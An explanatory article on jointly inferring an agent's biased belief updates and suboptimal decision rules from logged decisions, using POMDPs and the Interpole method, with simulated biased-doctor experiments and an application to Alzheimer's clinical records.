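# Inferring biased beliefs and suboptimal decisions together from observed behaviour

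## What is being inferred, and from what record?

An observer of someone's decisions under uncertainty can see the information the person received and the actions they took, but not the reasoning in between. In that reasoning, the person first updates a belief about something they cannot observe directly, such as whether a patient has a disease, and then chooses an action based on that belief. Inferring these two steps from behaviour is an inverse problem, meaning that it works backwards from effects to causes. Researchers in machine learning, economics and cognitive science have each developed methods for it, most of which assume that at least one of the steps is sound. The problem is harder when both steps may be faulty and the observer has no correct model of the environment to check them against.

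The cause of a bad decision matters in practice because it determines the remedy. If doctors send too many sick patients home because they overrate a test, somebody should tell them how accurate the test is. If they already know how accurate it is and simply accept too much risk, that information won't change their decisions.

### Beliefs and decision rules

The usual framework for describing such an agent is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain it with a robot that must find its way around an office building although its movements and its sensors are both unreliable. At every step the world is in some state s, which the agent cannot see. The agent takes an action a, the state may change, and the agent then receives an observation z. Two sets of probabilities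 govern the process:

- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the state becomes s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- O(z | a, s′) is the probability of observing z after action a has led to state s′.

The last part of the model is a reward function, which scores each action in each state. In a medical case, the hidden state might be whether the patient is sick. The actions are to run a test or to stop and give a diagnosis, and the observations are the test results.

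A robot that responded only to its latest observation would do the same thing in every corridor that looked alike, so it needs some memory. In a POMDP, this memory is a belief, which consists of the probabilities the agent currently assigns to the possible hidden states. A belief therefore includes how sure the agent is as well as its best guess. Two robots may have the same best guess about their location, but if one is 51% sure and the other is 99% sure, only the first has much reason to look for a landmark. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that if the belief is properly computed, further detail about past actions and observations adds no information about the current state.

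The belief update is the rule by which the agent revises its belief after an action and an observation. The Bayesian version carries the old belief forward through the possible changes of state, weights each state by how probable it makes the new observation, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Writing b for the old belief and b′ for the new one:

b′(s′) = O(z | a, s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(z | a, b)

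The sum is over all the states s that the world might have been in, and dividing by the overall probability of the observation rescales the result. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival. The other three look identical, and the agent begins with a belief of one third in each. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. If a wall at either end of the row blocks the move, it stays put. Before it looks around, its belief is about 7% for the first square, 30% for the second, 33% for the goal and 30% for the fourth. It then sees that it is not at the goal. Removing that 33% and rescaling the rest gives 10% for the first square and 45% each for the second and fourth.

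The decision rule is the mapping from a belief to the probabilities of the possible actions, written π(a | b). It gives probabilities because people do not always act the same way when they hold the same belief. One simple rule for a doctor would be to keep testing until she is 90% sure one way or the other. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra wanted to compute the optimal rule, the one with the highest expected reward over time, but someone who studies actual decisions cannot assume that the agent follows it. A decision rule is suboptimal if it does not maximise the agent's expected reward given its belief, whether or not that belief is accurate.

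### A doctor who trusts a test too much

For planning, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra assumed that the agent's model of the world was complete and correct, so the same transition function T and observation function O could describe both the world and how the agent updates its beliefs. An agent whose behaviour we observe may have an incorrect model, so we need to distinguish the environment dynamics from the agent's subjective model. The environment dynamics are how states actually change and how observations actually arise. The subjective model is what the agent assumes about these things, and the agent uses it to update its beliefs.

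*Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023) introduced Interpole, a method for estimating the belief update and the decision rule together. The paper simulates a doctor who starts out believing there is a 50% chance that a patient is sick and who can repeat a test. The test misses 40% of sick patients and wrongly flags 40% of healthy ones. The doctor is right about the rate of false alarms but thinks the test misses only 20% of sick patients. The patient neither recovers nor falls ill between tests, so T drops out of the formula and only the error rates matter.

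If the first result is negative, the doctor multiplies her 50% for "healthy" by 0.6, the chance that a healthy patient tests negative, and her 50% for "sick" by 0.2, which she believes is the chance that a sick patient tests negative. The products are 0.30 and 0.10, so she is now 75% sure the patient is healthy. A second negative result makes her 90% sure.

| Results so far | Her belief in health (test misses 20%) | Correct belief in health (test misses 40%) |
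|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One negative | 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75% | 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60% |
| Two negatives | 0.75 × 0.6 ÷ (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 90% | 0.6 × 0.6 ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 69% |

If half of 100 people are sick, on average 26 of the 100 will test negative twice, including 8 who are sick. The doctor would expect only 20 to test negative twice, including 2 who are sick.

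Using odds makes the calculation shorter. The doctor thinks each negative result multiplies the odds of health by 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3, but the correct factor is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Starting from even odds, two negatives bring her to 9 to 1, when the correct figure is 2.25 to 1. Taking the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, turns the multiplication into addition, so each result adds a fixed amount of evidence. A negative result adds about 1.10 for her, when it should add 0.41. A colleague who read the test correctly would need six negatives in a row to become 90% sure the patient was healthy. The doctor also overrates positive results, though by less. One positive result makes her 67% sure of sickness, when 60% would be right.

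Her arithmetic is correct, and the bias comes entirely from her subjective model. An agent whose subjective model is right can also update wrongly by departing from Bayes' rule. For example, a doctor who knew the true error rates but counted every result twice would be 84% sure that the patient was healthy after two negative results. Both kinds of error count as biased belief updates.

Now suppose that the doctor sends the patient home once she is 90% sure the patient is healthy. This rule is sound if discharging a sick patient is nine times as bad as treating a healthy one and she must either discharge or treat, because the risks then balance at exactly 90%. Even with a sound rule, the discharge is a mistake, because the correct probability is 69%.

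Her colleague faces the same stakes and reads the test correctly. He is 69% sure after two negative results, and he sends the patient home. His belief is accurate, but his decision rule is suboptimal because, on his own figures, discharge has four times the expected harm of treatment. He makes the same mistake as she does with the same patient, but for a different reason.

An observer who assumes that doctors read the test correctly will confuse the first doctor with the second. He calculates 69% from the true error rates, sees that she stopped there, and concludes that she settles for 69%. He would advise her to demand more certainty, which wouldn't help because she already insists on 90%. An observer who instead assumes that every doctor holds out for 90% would overestimate how much her colleague trusts the test.

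### What the observer has to work with

The data are logged decisions, a fixed record of past observations and actions. For one patient, the record might be "test, negative, test, negative, discharge". It does not include the doctor's beliefs or the patient's true state, so the observer never learns whether the discharged patient was sick. The observer also does not know how accurate the test is, and cannot run experiments, such as giving the doctor a better test or an invented case to see what she does. Inferring beliefs and decisions "without knowing the environment" means working under all these limits.

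The test's true accuracy would not reveal what the doctor believes about it, so not knowing the figure is less of a handicap than it may seem. An observer may be able to estimate the accuracy from the record, since repeated results on the same patient agree more often when a test is good, but that estimate describes only the test. Hüyük and colleagues stress that the environment dynamics are independent of the agent and could be learned from the observations alone. The doctor's opinion of the test affects what she does next, so her actions are evidence of it.

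An observer might conclude from a doctor's actions that she behaves as if a test missed 20% of sick patients. To call this a bias, the observer also needs the true rate, here 40%, which somebody has to supply or estimate.

Whether an observer can infer even the 20% from the record depends on whether it is identifiable. Two models are observationally equivalent if they give every possible record the same probability, so that no amount of such data can tell them apart. A quantity is identifiable if it takes the same value in all observationally equivalent models. If a scale displays only the combined weight of two parcels, then 2 + 3 kilos and 1 + 4 kilos are observationally equivalent, so the total is identifiable but the weight of each parcel is not. A longer record would solve the problem of having too few patients, but it would not make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable. The two doctors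 above agree about one patient with two negative results, but to be observationally equivalent they would have to match on every sequence of results, including those that mix positives and negatives. Their agreement on this patient does mean that the observer cannot assume the record will distinguish them.

### Where the question came from

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two research traditions that developed separately to study the inverse problem. Economists call it structural estimation. They fit a model of preferences and beliefs under which the observed choices would be optimal, then use it to predict how people would respond to a change such as a new tax. In 1987, John Rust extended this approach from single choices to sequences of choices. To make progress, economists commonly assume rational expectations, meaning that people's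 subjective beliefs about how the world changes match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. For the doctor, it means assuming that she reads the test correctly, which gives the 69%.

Rudolf Kalman posed a related problem in control theory in 1964, when he asked when a given control system is optimal. The machine-learning tradition began with Ng and Russell (2000). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This approach also assumes how well the agent decides and infers what it wants.

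Cognitive scientists then used the idea to explain how people understand each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people infer someone's goal from their actions by running a model of rational planning in reverse. They called the problem ill-posed because a few movements fit many states of mind. Their experiments used animated figures in mazes, and they assumed that each figure could see the whole maze, so its beliefs matched the actual environment.

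Two years later, the same three researchers dropped that assumption in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), which inverted a POMDP to infer beliefs and desires together. Its opening example has the same structure as the doctor's case. Harold walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have believed it was open, or he may have been almost certain it was closed but needed a book so badly that he went in case it was open. A weak belief that the library is open, combined with a strong desire for a book, produces the same walk as a strong belief with a weaker desire.

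A later version, in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), separates what an agent perceives, how it updates its beliefs and how it plans. In one example, a student walks past a Korean food truck, looks round a corner, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he wanted a Mexican truck, which was not in the scene, and had expected to find it round the corner.

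The agents in the 2011 and 2017 models can start from a false belief, but they revise it by Bayes' rule and then plan well apart from some random error. The researchers judged the models by whether their conclusions matched those of human onlookers, and the cartoon student being watched has no actual beliefs to recover. Someone auditing a doctor would instead want the model's conclusions to match the doctor's actual beliefs.

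Rawat and Rust note that there is still relatively little work on whether people make suboptimal choices because they cannot optimise or because their beliefs are wrong.

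## How does one model estimate the belief update and the decision rule at once?

Interpole has separate parameters for the belief update and the decision rule, and fits both to the same records. In the doctor's case, the unknowns are the error rates she assumes and the certainty she requires. Interpole searches for the combination of these values that makes the whole collection of records most probable.

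The observer supplies the records and lists the possible hidden states, actions and observations, but does not supply a reward function. The simulated doctor has two states (healthy and sick), three actions (test again, declare the patient healthy, declare the patient sick) and two observations (negative and positive). Choosing the states takes some judgement, but there are precedents in medicine. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Inverse Decision Modeling* that researchers often describe a disease such as progressive dementia with two to four discrete states.

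From these inputs Interpole estimates five things.

| Quantity | What it describes | Value for the simulated doctor |
|---|---|---|
| T | How she thinks a patient's state changes between tests | It never changes |
| O | How often she thinks each result occurs in sick and in healthy patients | The test misses 20% of the sick and wrongly flags 40% of the healthy |
| b₁ | Her belief before any results | 50% healthy |
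| μₐ, a "mean" vector for each action | Which beliefs lead to which action | On the scale of belief in health, 1.3 for "healthy", 0.5 for "test again" and −0.3 for "sick" |
| η, the inverse temperature | How consistently she acts on her belief | 10 |

The first three determine what she believes after any sequence of results. Interpole always updates by Bayes' rule, so it can represent a doctor's departure from the rule only as an error in T or O. For example, the doctor who knows the true error rates but counts every result twice has the same beliefs as a Bayesian who thinks the test is wrong 31% of the time, and Interpole can only describe her as the latter. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit. They call fitted parameters an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour and do not claim to describe what happens in a clinician's head.

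### From belief to action

The decision rule works by distance. Each action has a mean vector μₐ, which is a point in the same space as the beliefs, and the doctor is most likely to take the action whose point lies closest to her current belief b:

π(a | b) = exp(−η‖b − μₐ‖²) ÷ Σₐ′ exp(−η‖b − μₐ′‖²)

Here ‖b − μₐ‖² is the squared distance between the belief and the action's point, and the sum over all actions a′ makes the probabilities add up to one.

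With two states, a belief is a position on a line from 0 (certainly sick) to 1 (certainly healthy). The simulated doctor's point for "test again" is at 0.5 and her point for "healthy" is at 1.3. The midpoint is 0.9, so she switches from testing to sending the patient home at a 90% belief in health. The value 1.3 isn't a possible belief, but it doesn't need to be, because the points only set where the boundaries fall and how sharp they are. From the formula, the log-odds that she declares the patient healthy rather than testing again are 32 × (belief in health − 0.9).

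| Negative results in a row | Her belief in health | Chance that she now declares the patient healthy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | About 3 in a million |
| One | 75% | 0.8% |
| Two | 90% | 50% |
| Three | 96% | 89% |

So the simulated doctor is a little less strict than one who always stops at 90%, and the inverse temperature η controls how much less. If η were 1 instead of 10, with the same three points, she would send 35% of patients home after a single negative result. At η = 0 she picks each of the three actions a third of the time, whatever she believes. As η goes to infinity, she always takes the action with the nearest point, which gives a strict 90% threshold.

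With three states, such as normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia, the possible beliefs form a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The boundary between two actions is the set of beliefs equally far from the two actions' points. Setting the two squared distances equal cancels the ‖b‖² terms and leaves a straight line. One clinician to whom Hüyük and colleagues showed such a triangle asked whether the boundary had to be parallel to a side. It can run in any direction, because it crosses the line between the two points at a right angle.

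Straight boundaries make the rule easy to read, but they limit which rules the model can represent. With only two actions, a single line divides the triangle. Suppose a doctor orders a brain scan only when she is unsure whether a patient is normal or has dementia, and skips it when she is sure of either. No single line can separate the two corners where she is sure from the beliefs between them, so Interpole cannot represent her rule unless the observer adds actions or states.

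The form can still express a clinical guideline written as a decision tree. Hüyük and colleagues give the example of a guideline to test for the subtype of a disease if there is a "significant risk" that the patient has it. The doctor has to judge what counts as "significant". Interpole represents this threshold as the risk halfway between the points for "test for the subtype" and "stop and declare healthy", and estimates it from records of what doctors did.

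### The likelihood

To compare candidate values for the five quantities, Interpole computes how probable each set of values makes the records. For one patient, with actions a₁, a₂, … and observations z₁, z₂, …, the probability is a product of two parts:

[π(a₁ | b₁) × π(a₂ | b₂) × …] × [P(z₁ | b₁, a₁) × P(z₂ | b₂, a₂) × …]

The first bracket contains the action likelihoods, the probability of each action given the belief at that moment. The second contains the observation likelihoods, the probability of each result given the belief just before it. The belief update divides by this same probability, so one pass through the record yields both the beliefs and the second bracket. Multiplying over all patients gives the likelihood of the data.

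Under the doctor's own values, the probability of the record "test, negative, test, negative, declare healthy" is the product of an action part and an observation part. She almost certainly tests at the start, tests again with probability 0.99 after one negative, and stops with probability 0.50 after two, so the action part is about 0.50. She gives the first negative a probability of 0.4 and the second 0.5, so the observation part is 0.20. The whole record has a probability of about 0.10.

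Interpole is Bayesian, so it multiplies the likelihood by a prior, which describes how plausible the observer found each set of values before seeing the data. The product is proportional to the posterior, and Interpole returns the values at which the posterior is highest.

### The algorithm

No formula gives those values directly, so the algorithm starts from a guess and improves it. Hüyük and colleagues randomly draw the initial T, O and b₁. They place all the actions' points very close to the centre of the belief space, so the first simulated decision rule chooses actions almost purely by chance.

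Each round begins with a forward-backward pass, a standard technique for models with hidden states. The algorithm moves forward through a patient's record, computing the joint probability of each state and the results so far, then moves backward, computing the probability of the later results given each state. Combining the two gives the probability of each state at each moment, given the whole record. This differs from the doctor's belief at that moment, because she hadn't yet seen the later results. With her error rates, a patient with one negative is 75% likely to be healthy. After a second negative the probability is 90%, and since the patient's state hasn't changed, the 90% also applies to the time of the first test. The algorithm then counts the first result as nine tenths of a correct negative and one tenth of a missed case.

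The miss rate affects both the test results and what the doctor believed, and so how probable her actions were. For the rest of the round, Interpole therefore has to work out how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of her actions as well as of the results. If only the results mattered, the new estimate of the miss rate would be the expected number of missed cases divided by the expected number of tests on sick patients.

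This calculation runs through the chain of beliefs. For the last link, from belief to action, the formula is short:

∂ log π(a | b) ÷ ∂b = 2η(μₐ − μ̄)

where μ̄ is the average of all the actions' points, each weighted by the probability of its action at belief b. A record becomes more probable if the doctor's belief moves from that average towards the point for the action she took. Her belief after the second result depends on her belief after the first, which depends on b₁, and T and O enter at each link. Programmers train recurrent neural networks in the same way, by passing derivatives backwards from each output through all the earlier steps.

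Suppose the current guess is that the doctor thinks the test misses 40% of the sick and that she stops at 90%. Under that guess, the record of a patient sent home after two negatives is very improbable, because her estimated belief is only 69%. The record would be more probable if the miss rate were lower, which would raise her estimated belief, or if the points moved to bring the boundary down towards 69%. The gradient has a component in each direction, so the next guess generally includes some of both changes.

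At the start of the search, all the points lie close together, so μₐ − μ̄ is close to zero and the actions have almost no effect on T and O. The first steps therefore fit T and O mostly to the test results, and the actions gain influence only as the points spread out.

The algorithm finishes the round by taking a step to raise the expected log-posterior, which combines the forward-backward counts, the action likelihoods and the prior. Any step that raises this quantity cannot lower the posterior, so the algorithm doesn't need to find the best values in each round. Hüyük and colleagues used Adam, a variant of gradient ascent that adjusts its step sizes and may occasionally take a step that lowers the expected log-posterior. For this kind of fit, they treated 100 consecutive iterations without improvement as convergence. The search can still end at a local maximum, as with any method of this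 type.

Computing the gradient once takes on the order of nτ²S² × max(S, AZ) operations for n patients with τ time steps each, S states, A actions and Z observations. For 1,000 patients of the simulated doctor with ten steps each, this is about 2.4 million operations, which is trivial for a computer. Doubling the length of the records quadruples the number of operations.

### Why the decision rule contains no reward

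A more familiar approach would assume that the doctor pursues some goal and estimate her reward function. Her decision rule would then follow from that function and her beliefs about the future. In a common version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(q(b, a)), where q(b, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a at belief b and then keeps following the same rule. Interpole does not estimate a reward function. In their survey of such models, Jarrett and colleagues class it among methods that specify a decision rule directly.

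Two propositions by Hüyük and colleagues explain the choice in terms of computation. The first concerns the reward-based rule. Fitting it by gradient requires the derivative of log π(a | b) with respect to each parameter θ, which equals the derivative of q for the chosen action minus the average derivative over all actions. But q includes future rewards, so its derivative has the form:

∂q(b, a)/∂θ = (effect on the next step) + γ × (expected value of ∂q(b′, a′)/∂θ)

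Here b′ and a′ are the next belief and action, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The effect on the next step includes both the change in the immediate reward and the change in which beliefs are likely to follow. The unknown derivative appears on both sides, as the value of a state does in a planning problem. Evaluating the right-hand side also requires q, so one must first solve the doctor's planning problem. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that computing a single gradient is at least as hard as solving a POMDP, and fitting the model requires many gradients.

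The same recursion is manageable when the agent can see the state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) proved that applying it repeatedly converges to a unique answer, which is a finite table when there are finitely many states and actions. In a POMDP, the table would need an entry for each of infinitely many possible beliefs.

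Ordinary POMDP solvers cope with that by exploiting the shape of the value function, which is convex (it never bends downwards) as a function of the belief. Hüyük and colleagues argue that the "effect on the next step" isn't guaranteed to be convex. They are right, because the derivative with respect to a test's accuracy is the negative of the derivative with respect to its error rate, so if one bends upwards, the other bends downwards. But their counterexample, which has two states and one action, doesn't work as it stands. It holds the updated beliefs fixed while the transition probability changes. If the beliefs change too, the function becomes a straight line, which is convex.

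The second proposition, by contrast, uses mean vectors, so the probability of an action depends only on the current belief, which depends only on the past. There is no planning problem to solve, all the derivatives have explicit formulas, and the running time is the polynomial given above. But Interpole describes only when a doctor stops testing, not why. If she stops at 69%, the model doesn't distinguish between indifference to missed cases and a high cost of further tests. The observer needs other information to judge whether 69% is too low.

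### One model for the agent and the world

The likelihood uses the same T and O in its action part, to work out what the doctor believed, and in its observation part, to predict the results her patients received. These two uses conflict if she is wrong about the test, because the error rates she assumes explain her actions, while the true error rates explain the results.

The effect is visible in a single record. The table gives the probability of "test, negative, test, negative, declare healthy" under three candidate explanations, with the boundary equally sharp in each.

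| Explanation | Action part | Observation part | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks the test misses 20% and stops at 90% (the truth about her) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| She thinks it misses 40% and stops at 90% | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.0003 |
| She thinks it misses 40% and stops at 69% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

The second explanation fails because a doctor with those beliefs would almost never have stopped there. The third fits the actions nearly as well as the first and fits the results better, so it ranks first. But it is wrong about this doctor, because it attributes her actions to accepting too much risk when she actually overrates the test.

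Other records count against it. The biased doctor is 82% sure that the patient is healthy after two negatives and a positive, but only 75% sure after a single negative. She is about eight times as likely to stop in the first case. A doctor who read the test correctly would be 60% sure in both cases and would stop equally often. Patterns like this make it possible to infer her error rates from her actions, and the estimate depends on whether they outweigh the observation part.

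The observation likelihood can outweigh the evidence from the doctor's actions. Nearly all of the simulated doctor's patients receive at least two tests. For the first two results of 1,000 patients, the number of records in the simulation, the observation likelihood is roughly 10¹⁹ times as high at the true miss rate of 40% as at the 20% she believes, give or take several powers of ten. The evidence from her actions must be stronger than that to keep the estimate at 20%. Otherwise, the maximum-likelihood estimate will be closer to the truth about the test than her beliefs are, and the estimated boundary will shift to compensate. Collecting more records doesn't help, because both kinds of evidence grow in proportion to the number of patients.

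This follows from how the likelihood is built, and it fits poorly with the interpretation of T and O as the doctor's own assumptions. A model that separated the environment from those assumptions would generate results from the environment dynamics and beliefs from the subjective model. Jarrett and colleagues, all three of whom worked on Interpole, define behaviour this way in their later framework. The observation part of the likelihood then contains only the environment's parameters, so it is constant with respect to the doctor's beliefs and drops out when they are estimated.

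Herman and colleagues had already written a likelihood of this kind for agents that can see the state, with one set of parameters for the real dynamics and another for the agent's beliefs about them. But in their experiments, they assumed that the two sets were equal so that they could use both parts of the likelihood to train one model. Interpole's likelihood has the same form, but it is meant for studying agents for whom the two sets may differ.

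### What the prior can do

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer a useful way to think about the weight of the observation part. They also study agents that can see the state, and they estimate a reward function together with the agent's subjective model. They leave the real transitions out of the likelihood, on the grounds that these don't depend on what the agent believes. Then they bring the observed transitions back through the prior, so that the quantity to maximise becomes:

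log-probability of the actions + λ × log-probability of the observed transitions under the agent's model

The weight λ represents how accurate the observer thinks the agent's model is. At λ = 0 the observer assumes nothing about the model's accuracy, and a very large λ forces the model to match the data. Interpole's log-likelihood has the same form, with observations in place of transitions and λ fixed at 1. Fixing λ at 1 in effect amounts to assuming fairly strongly that the agent is right about the world, and nothing in the problem makes 1 the correct weight for a biased doctor.

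Interpole's own prior could help correct for this when there are few records, for example by giving more weight to error rates that doctors are known to believe in. But an ordinary prior has a fixed strength, so the two parts of the likelihood overwhelm it as records accumulate. The prior of Wei and colleagues keeps its influence because it contains one term for every observed transition, so it grows with the data. An observer can also resist the pull by fixing some parameters, which amounts to a prior that no evidence can change. Hüyük and colleagues do this in their simulation of the biased doctor, where they take T, η and b₁ as known. They fixed b₁ because changes in it could offset changes in O during training. Fixing these values leaves fewer ways to compensate for a wrong O, though it doesn't remove the pull on O itself.

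Setting λ to zero would remove the pull entirely, but a person's actions alone may not be enough to determine her internal model. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) fit the internal model only to actions, on tasks whose goals they know. They argue that fitting it to observed outcomes is a mistake, because a person acts on the outcomes she expects, which may not be the ones that occur. But they found that several internal models could explain the same actions equally well. With only one task, a model in which every action leads straight to the goal may fit perfectly. They therefore used several tasks and restricted the person's expectations to outcomes that are possible in the real environment. This restriction requires a correct model of that environment, which the observer of the doctor doesn't have.

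Wei and colleagues simulated an expert who crosses a five-by-five grid from one corner to the opposite one and cannot move diagonally. They then estimated the expert's reward and subjective model from 100 recorded walks. With a low weight (λ = 0.001), the estimated model often allowed diagonal steps, which tended to point towards the goal, and the estimated reward was high on squares far from the goal. With λ at 0.5 or 10, there were fewer impossible steps and the reward was concentrated nearer the goal. This is good evidence that some anchor to the data is necessary, but it doesn't support a high λ for biased agents, because the experiment did not include an expert with false beliefs about how the grid worked.

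### Estimating in two steps

The obvious alternative to joint estimation is to learn about the environment first. The observer fits T, O and b₁ to the test results, ignoring any information the results carry about the doctor's decisions. The observer then holds these parameters fixed, uses them to compute a belief at each moment, and fits the decision rule to the actions. Hüyük and colleagues include a method of this kind, called PO-MB-IL, among their comparisons. It has the same mean vectors as Interpole, and its objective differs only in that the actions don't influence T, O and b₁.

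The two-step method assumes that the doctor's beliefs are unbiased. Given enough records, it would therefore put her boundary close to 69%, and she would look like the colleague who accepts too much risk. The method is the limit in which λ becomes very large, and Interpole lies between that limit and a fit to the actions alone.

Joint estimation also helps when the agent understands the environment. Herman and colleagues simulated a traveller crossing open ground and forest. A step goes in the intended direction 80% of the time on open ground, but only 30% in the forest. A traveller who knows this chooses routes accordingly, so the routes are evidence about the terrain, even where the observer has seen few steps or none. Joint estimation recovered the movement probabilities more accurately than a method that first estimated them from the observed steps alone, and it needed far fewer recorded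 journeys to fit the behaviour well.

That result depends on the assumption that the traveller is right. When the actions and observations disagree, Herman and colleagues' method uses the actions to correct its estimate of the world, whereas an auditor would want to treat the disagreement as a sign of bias. A likelihood with one shared model cannot distinguish these two interpretations. With plenty of data, chance becomes a less plausible explanation for the disagreement, and an auditor can look for the disagreement directly by fitting T and O to the observations alone and comparing them with the joint estimate. Because the joint estimate is also fitted to the observations, a small gap between the two would not show that the doctor's beliefs were accurate.

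## Does the joint estimate recover a biased agent, and what has it found in medical records?

Researchers can check directly whether Interpole recovers an agent's beliefs only in a simulation, where they know the true beliefs. Hüyük and colleagues ran two simulations, one with a doctor who reads the test correctly (DIAG) and one with a doctor who overrates it (BIAS). They then applied Interpole to real medical records from a study of Alzheimer's disease, where nobody knows what the doctors believed.

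### A doctor who reads the test correctly

In DIAG, the doctor knows that both of the test's error rates are 40%. Hüyük and colleagues compared Interpole with four other methods:

- R-BC is a recurrent neural network that predicts the doctor's next action from the record so far. It has no explicit beliefs.
- PO-MB-IL is the two-step method described above.
- PO-IRL uses the same fitted environment but estimates a reward function in place of the actions' points.
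- Off. PO-IRL estimates the environment and the reward function together. It also assumes that the doctor's beliefs are unbiased.

They scored each method in three ways. Belief mismatch measures how far the estimated beliefs are from the doctor's own, and policy mismatch does the same for the probabilities of her actions. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Stopping-time error measures how far off a method's prediction is of when she stops testing. Both mismatches below are in thousandths, and lower is better for all three measures.

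| Method (DIAG) | Belief mismatch | Policy mismatch | Stopping-time error |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-BC | – | 6.7 ± 1.4 | 5.91 ± 1.29 |
| PO-MB-IL | 42.7 ± 34.0 | 47.9 ± 18.9 | 6.34 ± 1.48 |
| PO-IRL | 42.7 ± 34.0 | 62.1 ± 29.1 | 6.41 ± 1.80 |
| Off. PO-IRL | 26.1 ± 5.6 | 2.1 ± 0.2 | 5.42 ± 0.69 |
| Interpole | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.8 ± 0.2 | 5.38 ± 1.14 |

The two-step method does badly here even though its main assumption, that the doctor is unbiased, is true. This is probably because the results of such a weak test give only a noisy estimate of its error rates, which would also explain the wide spread of ±34. Interpole also uses the doctor's actions to estimate the error rates, which helps because her beliefs about the test are correct.

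The Off. PO-IRL method predicted stopping times almost as well as Interpole, but its belief mismatch was more than forty times as large. A model can therefore predict actions well and still be wrong about beliefs. This matters for the Alzheimer's records, where an observer can check only the actions.

### A doctor who overrates the test

In BIAS, the only change is that the doctor believes the test misses just 20% of sick patients. Hüyük and colleagues simulated 1,000 records of her decisions.

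| Method (BIAS) | Belief mismatch | Policy mismatch | Stopping-time error |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-BC | – | 191.8 ± 78.8 | 2.22 ± 0.45 |
| PO-MB-IL | 83.2 ± 3.03 | 125.4 ± 18.4 | 3.80 ± 0.19 |
| PO-IRL | 83.2 ± 3.03 | 144.0 ± 29.4 | 3.46 ± 0.22 |
| Off. PO-IRL | 84.9 ± 8.28 | 62.8 ± 7.5 | 3.12 ± 0.41 |
| Interpole | 3.8 ± 0.34 | 1.8 ± 0.6 | 2.14 ± 0.51 |

Interpole correctly put her threshold for declaring a patient healthy at about 90%. The two-step method put it at about 70%, as expected from a method that assumes her beliefs are unbiased. The small spread in the two-step method's belief mismatch (±3.03) suggests that it consistently reaches the wrong answer, so more records wouldn't help.

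The observation likelihood pulls Interpole's estimated error rates towards the true ones, but in this simulation the doctor's actions evidently provided enough evidence to counter most of that pull. For small errors, the divergence grows with the square of the gap between two beliefs, so Interpole's mismatch of 3.8, against 83.2 for the two-step method, means that its beliefs were typically off by about a fifth as much. The scores don't show whether the pull caused this remaining error.

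The success depended on Hüyük and colleagues supplying the correct values of b₁, T and η, which an observer of a real doctor would not have. Supplying b₁ avoided what they call "invariances" between b₁ and O. Interpole had to estimate five of the nine numbers that describe this doctor: the two error rates she assumes and the points for her three actions.

The most important number they supplied is the initial belief. A doctor who reads the test correctly but starts out 80% sure that a patient is healthy will also be 90% sure after two negative results. In practice, an observer would have to work out whether a doctor overrates her test or thinks that few of her patients are sick. BIAS doesn't test whether Interpole can do this, because the algorithm is given her starting belief of 50%.

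Neither simulation includes the colleague, who has accurate beliefs but stops at 69%. The doctor uses the same decision rule in DIAG and BIAS, and only her belief about the test differs. So the simulations show that Interpole can detect a biased belief when the decision rule is strict, but not that it can recognise a lax rule when the beliefs are accurate. The simulated doctor also follows exactly the kind of model that Interpole fits, with Bayesian updates and choices by distance, which is the most favourable case for any estimation method.

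### The Alzheimer's records

The real records come from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), which follows volunteers at research sites in the United States and Canada. Hüyük and colleagues began with 1,737 patients. They dropped visits without a dementia rating and visits that came a year or more after the previous one. This left 1,626 patients, typically with three visits each, six months apart.

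The model has three hidden states: normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. At each visit, the doctor decides whether to order a brain MRI. The observations combine the patient's dementia rating, in three categories, with the volume of the hippocampus (a brain region involved in memory) if there was a scan. Hüyük and colleagues fixed η at 1 because, with only two actions, changing the distance between their points can have the same effect as changing η.

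These records are short for inferring how beliefs are updated. Interpole starts every patient's record from the same initial belief, so the first decision reflects no update. A typical record contains two decisions that reflect one.

Hüyük and colleagues measured accuracy partly by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here, AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of a scan to a randomly chosen visit with a scan than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Interpole scored 0.60 ± 0.04, about the same as the neural network R-BC at 0.61 ± 0.05. The two-step method and Off. PO-IRL both scored 0.54, and PO-IRL scored 0.51. Interpole lost little accuracy by being interpretable, but none of the methods predicted scans well.

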